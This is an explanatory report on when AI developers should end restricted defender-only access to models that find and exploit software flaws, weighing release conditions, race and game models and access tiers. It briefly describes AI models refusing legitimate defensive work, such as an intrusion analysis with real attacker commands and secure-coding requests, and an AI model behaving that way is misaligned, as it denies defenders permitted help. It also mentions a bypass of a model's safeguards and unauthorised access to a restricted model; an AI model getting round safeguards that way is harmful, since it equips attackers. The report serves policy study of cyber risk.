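# When to End a Defender-Only Period for AI Cyber Capabilities: Release Conditions, How to Verify Them and How They Fail

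## What a defender-only period is and what it means to end one

A defender-only period is the time when an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws is available to selected defenders but not to the public. AI developers have run such periods since April 2026. They restrict access because a model that finds a flaw in a hospital's network for the hospital's security team will find it just as readily for an intruder. The developer keeps control of the model, and someone must decide when organisations and people outside the approved list may use it.

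Ending a defender-only period early gives attackers the tool while the flaws it finds are still unfixed. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) favour restriction, but in *Beyond Glasswing* they acknowledge that a late end keeps useful models off the market, makes a developer's claims about its model hard for outsiders to check, and divides the world into those who have the tool and those who do not. Schools, hospitals and utilities with little money for security are mostly among those without it, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*.

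### Why defenders need more time than attackers

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent, such as reading another customer's files or taking over the machine. It is called a zero-day as long as the makers do not know about it. An exploit is the code, or the series of steps, that uses a vulnerability to break in. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate skills, and exploiting has been slow work for experts. Just Security reports that attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 per cent of known vulnerabilities.

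A patch is a code change that removes a vulnerability. Patch deployment means installing that change on the machines that run the software. A patch protects a machine only once it is installed there, so if a browser maker publishes a fix on Monday, a laptop that has not updated by Friday is still vulnerable.

An attacker with a capable model needs only one vulnerability and one working exploit, which may now take minutes or hours. Defenders need more time. The software's maintainers must confirm the report, write a patch, test it for side effects and release it. Then the administrators at every bank or port that runs the software must test the patch on their own systems and schedule downtime to install it. Skipping the testing isn't safe. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike brought airports to a halt, as Ee and Kraprayoon recall. Patches are usually installed weeks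 to months after release, and some old systems never get one.

So far AI has shortened the attacker's part of this work more than the defender's. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. Models help to write patches, but they cannot give a water utility the downtime it needs to install them. If a developer released such a model to everyone at once, attackers could make full use of it the same day, while many defenders could take months to do so. The defender-only period is meant to close that gap. Researchers call this period an adaptation buffer, meaning the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, which society can use to prepare.

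Defenders can fail to use the time that a defender-only period gives them. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a lockdown, which works only with an exit strategy, and cite China's zero-Covid policy as a warning. The policy kept infections down for two years, but the vaccines were weaker than those used elsewhere and too few elderly people took them, so many people died when the policy ended. A long defender-only period could likewise leave the people it protects no better prepared than a short one.

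### How Project Glasswing began

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and a programme for limiting who could use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, most of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model found several vulnerabilities and combined them into an exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The maintainers had patched these flaws before Anthropic described them.

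The programme was meant to put the capability to defensive use before it spread to people who would use it for other purposes. Eleven partners joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June it counted roughly 50 initial partners and added about 150 more from over 15 countries. The new group included more organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

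Anthropic wrote in the same June announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Even after its expansion, Glasswing's two hundred organisations were at most about one in a thousand of these.

Other developers made different choices about who gets access. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives users more powerful cyber capabilities as they pass stricter identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this approach with Anthropic's, which gave access to a much smaller group. Flynn (2026) announced Google's Fairwind Program in September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. The program offers the company's most advanced cyber model to more than 650 partners, with priority for governments, operators of critical infrastructure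 and large technology platforms.

Glasswing began without an end date, and Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Its stated goal was to let users deploy "Mythos-class models" at scale once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. A decision to end the period therefore concerns a level of capability rather than a particular model. Mythos Preview already has successors, and a developer could retire the original without ending the defender-only period.

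### The steps of release

Since April, developers seem to have been ending defender-only periods in steps rather than all at once, with each step giving more people more of the capability. Two terms are needed to tell these steps apart. Dual-use cyber work means tasks that serve both defence and attack, such as writing an exploit. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer.

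| Step | What people outside the first group receive | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wider vetted access | The model itself, with fewer blocks, after a check of identity and purpose | Yes, account by account |
| Defensive outputs only | Patches, alerts or lists of flaws from a product that runs the model out of sight | Yes, though users keep the outputs they have |
| Public release with dual-use cyber work blocked | The model for ordinary tasks | Yes, by cutting off every user or tightening the block |
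| Public release without the block | The whole cyber capability, on the developer's servers | Yes for access; no for the exploits that users have already made |
| Publication of the weights | A copy to run, alter and pass on | No |

Developers need not take the steps in this order. Anthropic widened Glasswing on 2 June and a week later released Claude Fable 5 to the public with dual-use cyber work blocked. In August it began to offer the defensive outputs of its restricted model, Claude Mythos 5, through security products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justified this change on the ground that misuse is most likely where a user can steer the model directly. On 6 October, Anthropic widened vetted access again.

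That October change shows that "access" can mean very different things. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set up three tiers for approved security professionals. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised attacks on a client's or employer's own systems. Specialized Access, to which Glasswing's members move, is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. The entry requirements also differ. An individual with a paid account can apply for Defense Access with a government photo ID and a description of the work, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives a target of two days for a reply. Only organisations can apply for the other two tiers, and the US government takes part in every review for Specialized Access.

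The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that, on a set of 50 cyber tasks, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked every task for ordinary users, 46 for users with Defense Access and none for users with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access the model completed 34 of the tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a similar pattern for OpenAI's own defender programme, Daybreak. In tests of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 per cent, the same model in the entry tier answered 2.0 per cent, and a special cyber model in the upper tier answered 95 per cent. The entry tiers allow much defensive work that these tests leave out. Still, a developer that admits ten thousand more people to an entry tier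 has released far less capability than one that admits a few hundred to an upper tier, and a count of approved users does not show this difference.

Releasing a model to the public does not necessarily end a defender-only period. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the level it calls Critical, meaning that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had explained two days earlier that advanced cyber work would go first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak's entry tier. Astra was therefore public for most purposes in September, but a defender-only period had just begun for the cyber work that made it dangerous. By the same reading, the period that Anthropic opened with Glasswing was still running in October, six months after Glasswing's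 launch, because Anthropic's generally available models still blocked most cyber work.

### What a developer can take back

Every row of the table except the last involves a hosted model, which users can reach only through servers controlled by the developer or a partner. A developer can withdraw a hosted model after release, as Anthropic did in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. The US government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and three days after the two models were released it barred foreign nationals from using either. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

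A model can therefore be withdrawn even after reaching hundreds of millions of people, the figure given in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Vetted defenders lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else, and a set of US organisations got it back only after the government's approval on 26 June. The episode also shows that the developer does not always decide who gets access. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

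A developer that withdraws a hosted model stops new use, but it cannot recall exploits that people have already written, their knowledge of where flaws lie, or answers that a rival has collected to train its own model. Ee and Kraprayoon consider this last practice, called adversarial distillation, very hard to prevent. If the developer makes the model open-weight by publishing its weights, it cannot stop new use either, because anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and remove the safeguards. Someone who must decide with little evidence can therefore risk admitting a new tier of vetted users, whose accounts can be closed, but should not risk publishing the weights.

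### Five conditions and three questions

A release condition, or trigger, is a stated fact or date that, once met, ends the defender-only period or extends access to a wider group. Five conditions come up repeatedly. A fixed date ends the period on a day that the developer names in advance, whatever has happened by then. Under a parity condition, the developer releases its model when an open-weight model performs as well on a named test at a stated budget, since attackers then have the capability anyway. A patching condition is met when the critical flaws that the model has exposed are fixed on the systems people use. An exploitability condition is met when a given attacker succeeds less often at producing a working exploit against current software, or has to spend more to produce one. A safeguard condition is met when the measures meant to stop misuse of a hosted model are ready, including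 refusals, monitoring, account controls and classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers).

Three questions apply to each release condition. Can someone other than the party that wants a particular answer verify it? Can it be gamed, so that it appears met or unmet while the underlying facts stay the same? Can it stall, so that it is never met and restricted access continues indefinitely?

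In June, for example, Anthropic said that before general access it would need "highly robust safeguards" against misuse of the model's cyber capabilities, and that to its knowledge no developer had them yet. It attached no figure to "highly robust", so outsiders can't check whether the condition is met, and the company could declare it met next month or in five years without contradicting itself. Ten days later Anthropic wrote that perfect resistance to bypasses of safeguards does not appear to be possible today, for itself or any other developer. If "highly robust" is read strictly enough to mean perfect, nobody currently knows how to meet the condition, and general access could stall.

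## Testing whether the period still protects anyone

A stalled condition does the most harm when the restriction has stopped protecting anyone, so a decision under any of the five conditions needs a test of whether the restriction still protects anyone. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats this as a race in which the selected defenders must deploy protection before attackers obtain a substitute for the model and before the developer releases the model to the public. Receiving the model or writing a patch that nobody has installed does not count as deployment. More time gives unprepared defenders no head start once attackers have a substitute, and it adds nothing to the head start of defenders who have already finished deploying.

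A substitute is any other way to get an adequate equivalent of the restricted capability, such as a rival's model, stolen weights or resold access. What counts as adequate depends on the task. An open-weight model may find flaws as well as the restricted one but be unable to carry out an intrusion across a company's network by itself. Anyone applying the test must therefore name the capability first, and that choice can determine the result. A developer that wants to keep its model restricted can insist that a substitute match it on every task, while a customer who wants it released can point to a single benchmark on which a substitute does as well.

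Each of the five release conditions relates to the race between defenders fixing flaws and attackers gaining the ability to exploit them. A fixed date sets when the race ends. Parity with an open-weight model suggests that attackers gained that ability before defenders finished. Patched flaws suggest that defenders finished first, and lower exploitability is a check that their patches made a difference. Safeguards reduce what an attacker gains from a public release, so a developer with good ones can reasonably release the model before defenders have finished.

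### The odds that defenders finish in time

Commey expresses the race as a probability, P, that depends on three quantities:

- μ (mu) is the rate at which selected defenders turn access into working protection. A rate of 2.5 a year means that they take 1/2.5 of a year on average, or about five months.
- λ (lambda) is the rate at which attackers obtain an adequate substitute. A rate of 0.95 a year means that they take a little over a year on average.
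- τ (tau) is the length of the defender-only period in years.

The model assumes that both rates stay constant and that the two sides proceed independently. The chance that the defenders are still unprotected at time t is then e^(−μt), and the chance that attackers still lack a substitute is e^(−λt). Multiplying them gives e^(−(μ+λ)t), the chance that the race is still open. In the next short interval dt, the defenders finish with probability μ dt. Adding up these chances over every moment from the start of the period to its end gives the probability that defenders finish in time:

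P = ∫₀^τ μ e^(−(μ+λ)t) dt = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ+λ) is the share of races that defenders would win if the period never ended. The expression in brackets is the chance that somebody wins before the public release.

With Commey's illustrative values, μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, the same reasoning gives the chance of each outcome (the 90-day row exceeds 100 because of rounding):

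| Length of the period | Defenders deploy first | Attackers get a substitute first | Public release comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 18% | 7% | 75% |
| 90 days | 42% | 16% | 43% |
| 168 days | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| One year | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| No end | 72% | 28% | 0% |

Short periods fail mostly because the developer releases the model while defenders are still working, and long ones fail because attackers find another way. Extra time also helps less as the period gets longer. The first 30 days add 18 percentage points to the defenders' chances, while the last six months of a year-long period add 11. Extending the period indefinitely beyond a year would add only two or three more.

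Even a long period does little good when defenders are slow and attackers are fast. Commey gives the example of defenders who need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers who need three months (λ = 4). A one-year period would then succeed about 11 per cent of the time, and so would a period that never ended. The developer therefore gains almost nothing by extending the period. Helping defenders deploy in five months instead of two years would raise the one-year period's success rate to 38 per cent.

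Because the formula assumes constant rates, if neither side has finished by day 200, defenders have the same 42 per cent chance of finishing first in the next 90 days as they had in the first 90. A reviewer therefore learns little from how long a defender-only period has lasted and has to find out whether either side has finished. Constant rates also overstate defenders' chances over short periods. Defenders have to complete several steps in order, so few will finish in the first weeks, and the true figure for 30 days is probably below 18 per cent.

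Commey also proves that as attackers become faster, the best length for the period shrinks towards zero, provided that the head start is its only benefit and that waiting has some downside. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models the timing of release as a game between a laboratory, defenders and an adversary, likewise attributes the protection to the gap between the defenders' capabilities and the adversary's.

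### Whom the restriction delays

The formula uses one rate for all attackers, but a restriction affects some much more than others. Capable attackers, whom Commey calls sophisticated, are state agencies, organised criminal groups and others with the means to get round a restriction. They can steal weights, train their own model on a hosted model's answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers have few of these options and would act only if access were cheap and easy.

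Defenders outside the approved list also look for substitutes, but they may find them more slowly than capable attackers do. They can't steal weights, and many have neither the money nor the staff to run a large model themselves. In Commey's illustrative case, the restriction delays these defenders more than it delays capable attackers. The defenders find substitutes at a rate of 0.70 a year and the attackers at 0.95, so after a year the defenders have a 50 per cent chance of holding one and the attackers a 61 per cent chance.

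By the same arithmetic, if an immediate release gives everyone the capability at once, it adds e^(−λt) to each group's chance of having it at time t, where λ is that group's own rate. At one year, this adds 39 percentage points for capable attackers, 50 for outside defenders and nearly 100 for opportunistic attackers, whose rate is close to zero. Opportunistic attackers are therefore the strongest reason to keep a restriction, because almost none of them would have the capability by then without a release, whereas many capable attackers would.

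Commey calls outside defenders' disadvantage "access inversion" and proves that it also holds over the long run. The proof uses a discount rate ρ (rho), the yearly rate at which later harms and benefits count for less. A group that finds substitutes at rate λ has the capability for a discounted total of λ/(ρ(λ+ρ)) years. This total rises with λ, so capable attackers get more use of the capability than outside defenders under a restriction if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster.

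Outside defenders face several obstacles. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that price, infrastructure or another state's export decision can cut a country's defenders off from frontier models that its adversaries use. Safeguards can also obstruct them. Commey recounts how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, tried to analyse an intrusion into its systems in July 2026. It first tried commercial models, but they refused requests containing the attacker's real commands, so it finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself. A small hospital would not have the skill or the machines to do this. Anthropic's public models can block even programmers who are only trying to write secure code, and in October the company was still working to reduce these false alarms.

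Release can also add more capability to attackers than to defenders. Commey considers a case where defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and capable attackers at 0.2. After a year, release would add about 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders. In another case, attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, at 2 a year against 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to attackers. Release then adds slightly more capability to the attackers, 0.68 units against 0.61. The argument from access inversion therefore needs evidence that outside defenders are slower than attackers to find substitutes, and that the model helps both groups about equally.

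It is uncertain how many people would become attackers if they had easy access. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a person with no hacking experience used an AI agent to solve four of five challenges from a hacking competition. The experiment had one main subject, who was also the researcher and had a background in systems engineering. Competition challenges also differ from attacks on defended networks. The result suggests that a model can replace some missing skill, but it doesn't show how many people would use one to commit crimes.

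### When release does more good than restriction

If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, restricting the model no longer denies that state anything, but it still keeps the model from outside defenders and opportunistic attackers. Commey's comparison for this case starts with the yearly harm that defenders would prevent with the model, adds the model's other yearly benefits and subtracts the yearly harm from new opportunistic misuse. Release is better if the result exceeds ρ times the one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights. Proof that a capable attacker has a substitute is therefore a reason to reconsider the restriction, but not enough to end it.

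This case may already have arrived. A few weeks before the end of October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to the argument but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming. One month without visible disaster is weak evidence about opportunistic misuse, because it takes time for attackers to build a model into their work and for victims to notice.

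Commey also works out how fast capable attackers must be before immediate release beats permanent restriction. In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, the threshold is

λ* = ρ × θ/(1 − θ)

θ (theta) is the amount by which release would be worse than restriction if capable attackers could never find a substitute, divided by the total discounted harm that those attackers would do with the model. Release is better if attackers find a substitute faster than a threshold rate. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, a θ of 0.5 puts that threshold at 0.35 a year, which corresponds to an average of nearly three years to find a substitute. A θ of 0.75 raises it to 1.05 a year, or an average of a little over eleven months.

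There may be no threshold. If θ is 1 or more, opportunistic misuse or the permanent loss of control outweighs the benefits of release, however quickly capable attackers find a substitute. If θ is zero or less, release is at least as good as continued restriction, even if those attackers never find one. The threshold falls when release reaches enough independent defenders to add protection that a selected few could not. For example, a volunteer who maintains an obscure library may know its code better than any large company's security team, but release adds no protection there if the volunteer doesn't use the model.

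### Four policies compared

To weigh all these effects together, Commey simulated four policies that differ in who gets the model and when. In this version, harm rises faster than capability, so a large gap in the attackers' favour does disproportionate damage. Each policy's score is its discounted benefits minus its discounted harms and one-time losses.

With the illustrative values, a defender-only period of 1.72 years followed by publication of the weights scored best, at −1.067. Publishing the weights immediately with safeguards scored nearly as well, at −1.112, while permanent restriction scored −1.459 and publishing with minimal restrictions scored −1.955. The 1.72-year figure is not a recommendation, because the simulation capped the period at two years and the best length fell close to that cap.

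Commey then varied thirteen inputs together, including the speed of attackers and defenders, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the cost of delay, and recorded which policy scored best at each of 2,048 combinations. Repeating the exercise with wider ranges for the inputs changed the results considerably:

| Policy | Combinations won, main ranges | Combinations won, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
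| Publish the weights at once, with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-only period, then publish the weights with safeguards | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Keep access restricted permanently | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Publish the weights at once, with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrower ranges, permanent restriction won only 7.7 per cent of combinations and minimally restricted publication 0.5 per cent. Permanent restriction's share can therefore be a thirteenth or a third, depending on how wide the analyst makes the ranges. These shares count combinations and are not probabilities, so 43.6 per cent does not mean that immediate publication has a 43.6 per cent chance of being right. Many of the wins were also narrow. The defender-only period won 642 combinations, 118 of them by less than 0.01 on the scoring scale, where the typical margin between the best two policies was 0.227.

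Within the ranges Commey tested, the case for permanent restriction depends more on how many opportunists a release would equip than on how quickly capable attackers find a substitute. Permanent restriction won 2.5 per cent of input combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2 per cent in the highest. Its share changed less with the speed of capable attackers' substitution, falling from 25.3 per cent in the slowest quarter of the range to 12.9 per cent in the fastest. The case also depends on the benefits of openness. Commey assumed that open release brings larger benefits than restriction, such as privacy and local control, and permanent restriction won 31.5 per cent of combinations where that advantage was smallest but 6.5 per cent where it was largest.

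A company like Anthropic would probably next open a hosted model to any customer, with the cyber capability included, and still close the accounts of people who misuse it. None of the four policies in Commey's model matches this step, and "public release" there means publishing the weights. Opening a hosted model would probably cause less opportunistic misuse and less permanent loss than publication, so the simulated shares are little help in deciding whether to do it. The probability formula is easier to apply, because it depends only on whether defenders finish before the release, whatever form the release takes.

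### What the model leaves out

This model of the race assumes that the selected defenders keep the restricted AI model to themselves. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that the group guessed the model's location from what earlier leaks had revealed about Anthropic's practices. The group had not used the model for attacks. If they had been attackers, they would have won the race on the first day, no matter how long it takes on average for a substitute to become available.

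The formula also counts a deployment as protection even if the patch is faulty. If one patch in ten fails to close the hole, the 42 per cent chance for a 90-day period falls to 37 per cent. The formula describes one representative deployment and leaves out how unevenly patches spread.

Common shocks are a larger omission. The model treats attackers' and defenders' progress as independent, but publishing one strong open-weight model could give many attackers, and some outside defenders, a substitute on the same day. Defenders who were still working would then lose their races at the same time. Commey also leaves out sudden withdrawals, such as when vetted defenders lost Mythos 5 in June.

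Even a complete model would need numbers that nobody has. Commey lists six: how long capable attackers need to obtain a substitute, how long outside defenders need to obtain one, how long it takes to get protection in place after receiving a model, how much harm newly equipped opportunists would do, how much extra protection wider participation would bring, and how often and for how long a provider's controls block legitimate defensive work. Without records of these, an outsider can't distinguish a real head start from privileged access that protected nobody. The developer is best placed to keep such records, but it earns money from restricted access whether or not that access protects anyone, so Commey considers the developer's preference a poor guide to the public interest.

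The nearest public figures for the attackers' rate, λ, are the lags between closed and open-weight models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months on the institute's cyber tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3. If attackers took four to seven months on average to obtain a substitute, λ would be between 1.7 and 3. With μ still at 2.5, even an unlimited period would then succeed only 45 to 59 per cent of the time, instead of 72 per cent. But a group with stolen access needs less time than the lag between release dates, and one that lacks the hardware to run a large model needs more.

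Evidence on the defenders' rate comes from Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large US firms that had Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic barred from its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures. They took no longer to fix the flaws that outsiders reported, and Linux distributors passed the fixes on as quickly as before. Firms without access may also have benefited. Independent researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code, although part of the fall may continue an earlier trend.

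These results cover only disclosed flaws. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month, but Mosk estimates that access added only roughly 470 disclosures a month. Most of the flaws the model had found were therefore still waiting to be fixed or announced, and μ may be much lower for them than for the disclosed ones.

Attacks did not clearly decline either. The share of the Glasswing firms' disclosed vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell from 1.4 per cent by about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change relative to other large non-Chinese firms. The share fell because the firms had disclosed many more flaws that attackers were not using. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks but are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall. Mosk also could not observe when users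 installed the patches, and users are protected only once they do.

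## Setting a fixed end date

A fixed end date needs none of these measurements once someone has chosen it. The developer announces the date in advance, and outsiders with an ordinary account can check whether the release happened on time. A date is also the hardest of the five conditions to stall, because it arrives unless someone changes it, while flaws may stay unpatched for years and safeguards may never be good enough.

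A fixed end date stays the same whatever happens before it. If attackers obtain a substitute in the second week, outside defenders still wait out the remaining months. If a power company has patched only one system in ten by the end date, the model still comes out. Whoever picks the date has to forecast how long defenders will need and how long attackers will go without a substitute. At Commey's illustrative rates, there is a 43 per cent chance that a 90-day period will end before defenders finish their work or attackers obtain a substitute.

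The promise must also specify which capabilities will be released. "General release on 1 March" could mean a hosted model that writes exploits for any customer, or the same model with dual-use cyber work blocked. A developer that releases the blocked version, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in July, has kept its promise without ending the defender-only period. If the developer publishes a set of test requests along with the date, anyone can submit them that day to check whether the capability is available.

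### What a deadline does to the people who patch

Security researchers have used time limits for individual vulnerabilities for years. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's vendor and sets a date for publishing the details, whether or not a patch exists by then. Arora, Telang and Xu modelled how long this delay should be in 2008. In their model, which *The Oracle's Gambit* summarises, a coordinator chooses the disclosure date and the vendor chooses when to patch. Immediate publication exposes users before a patch exists, and permanent secrecy gives the vendor little reason to hurry, so an intermediate deadline serves users best. The industry settled on 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

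That result about incentives is theoretical. For empirical evidence, *The Oracle's Gambit* cites a 2005 study by Rescorla, who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing vulnerabilities makes software much better. Rescorla asked a broader question than whether vendors patch faster to meet a deadline, but the finding matters here because a deadline could speed up patches for reported flaws and still leave many unreported ones. Glasswing has no end date, so its partners' record doesn't show how they would have patched under one.

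A disclosure deadline applies to one vendor and one flaw that the vendor knows about, but a model's release date applies to everyone who runs vulnerable software, including people who don't know they run it. A browser maker inside Glasswing with forty open reports has a strong reason to fix the flaws before the release date. A water utility outside the programme faces the same date without a list of flaws or any extra downtime to install patches. The date therefore probably gives the vendors who write patches a stronger incentive to act than it gives the administrators who install them.

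Disclosure deadlines have worked only when attackers didn't already know about the flaw, the vendor patched it before anyone else found it, and users could install the patch before attackers turned it into an exploit. AI weakens all three conditions. Several groups can now easily find the same flaw independently, and the time from patch to exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt et al.) concludes that defenders' head start now has to come from the timing of the model's release.

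### The choice of a date as a game

They model that choice as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a decision and the others respond. The laboratory leads by committing to a window during which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous one. A window of zero is an immediate public release. The laboratory can also choose an embargo, which keeps the new model from both.

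The defender and the attacker then race over one or more flaws. For each flaw, the defender has to find it, then write, test and ship a patch, which spreads gradually to users' machines. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once a patch has shipped, the attacker can also take a shortcut by comparing the patched program with the old one. In each round, each side attempts one step on one flaw and succeeds with a fixed probability, except that shipping always succeeds. A side that fails can try again in the next round. An attacker with a working exploit can use it every round, and each use does damage in proportion to the share of machines still unpatched.

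The game lasts 48 rounds. The researchers solve it backwards from the last round to find each side's best play, then pick the window with the highest payoff for the laboratory. That payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for every round in which the laboratory withholds the model from the attacker.

A round stands for seven days. Software companies take about 63 days on average to fix a known vulnerability on their systems, so the researchers let a shipped patch reach every machine after nine rounds. Nobody has measured the success rates for the individual steps. The researchers obtained them by having one AI model, GPT-5.1, play five security experts, among them a malware analyst and a compliance officer, who estimated the rates from published test results. For the two models that matter most here, the average estimates were:

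| Step | Chance of success per round with Claude Opus 4.6 | With Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Turn a shipped patch into an exploit | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

A step takes, on average, one divided by its success rate in rounds, so the table's success rates can be used to calculate how long each side needs. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 rounds to get a working exploit for a single flaw, or about seven rounds (50 days). The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 rounds to ship a patch, or about ten rounds (71 days), and then nine more days until every machine has it. The defender succeeds at each step at least as often as the attacker but has more steps to complete. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the exploit takes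 about 82 days on average, and the defender ships the patch a week and a half earlier.

This is why giving both sides a better model doesn't help the defender much. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o, the weakest in the comparison, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency in the game rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare rose only from −13.79 to −13.22. A defender-only window does help. With two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview lasted 24 rounds (168 days) and lowered attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. With one flaw, the typical best window was 12 rounds (84 days).

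To see how far the answer depends on the simulated experts, the researchers drew 150 sets of success rates for each of four successive releases, spread according to how much the experts disagreed. These runs used one flaw. The windows below are converted from rounds to days:

| New model, with the one before it | Draws in which a window beat the alternatives | Median best window | Middle 80% of windows |
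|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, after GPT-4o | 87% | 175 days | 56 to 252 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, after o4-mini | 85% | 133 days | 63 to 175 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, after Opus 4.5 | 80% | 77 days | 14 to 105 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, after Opus 4.6 | 95% | 84 days | 63 to 105 days |

Early access for defenders always won in at least 80 per cent of draws, but its best length varied widely. For a modest upgrade such as Opus 4.6, two weeks was within the plausible range. The game therefore gives little support for applying one standard number of days to every model.

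### What the 84 and 168 days rest on

The game assumes that the attacker stays a full generation behind until the window closes, so no attacker steals the model, buys access to it or finds an open-weight equivalent. Suppose instead that attackers take four to seven months on average to get a substitute, the lag that the UK AI Security Institute measured for open-weight models, and that those still without one have the same chance of getting it each day. They would have a substitute before the window ends 33 to 50 per cent of the time if it lasts 84 days, and 55 to 75 per cent of the time if it lasts 168 days. In those cases, the last weeks of the window hold back only people without a substitute.

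The cost of delay is also an assumption. The researchers had no public data on it, so they tried values from 0 to 0.5 per round and chose 0.05, which is in the range where the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. One round of attacks on a single, wholly unpatched flaw does 1 unit of damage, so withholding the model for a week is assumed to do a twentieth as much harm as a week of such attacks. With this value, a 24-round window has a delay cost of 1.2 and a welfare gain of 3.48. At 0.15 per round, the delay cost would be 3.6, and releasing the model at once would be better than waiting 24 rounds, though a shorter window might still be better than immediate release.

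Patches spread too quickly in the game because the researchers treat 63 days, the average time a machine takes to get its patch, as the time by which the last machine has one. If patches spread evenly over that period, the average machine gets one after about a month instead of 63 days.

The game, on the other hand, makes attackers too slow at turning a shipped patch into an exploit. Every step takes at least a week, and this one takes an attacker with Mythos Preview more than three weeks on average, although *The Oracle's Gambit* itself reports that it now takes hours. The game also handles at most three flaws at a time, while Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious ones in about a month.

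The window should probably be longer if patching is slower than the game assumes, and shorter if substitutes arrive sooner. The 80 to 95 per cent figure doesn't reflect any of these errors, because the draws varied only the success rates, and all five experts were the same AI model. Landolt and colleagues say their results identify a strategy, not a precise duration. The game supports giving defenders a head start when attackers really are a generation behind, but it gives much weaker grounds for choosing 84 days over 50 or 120.

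Who picks the date also matters. The laboratory in the game counts the defender's welfare in full, but a real company may care more about lost sales. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that such a company could choose a shorter window than is best for society. A company that earns more from exclusive access than it would from general release has an incentive to choose a longer window than is best.

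### The 30 days in Executive Order 14409

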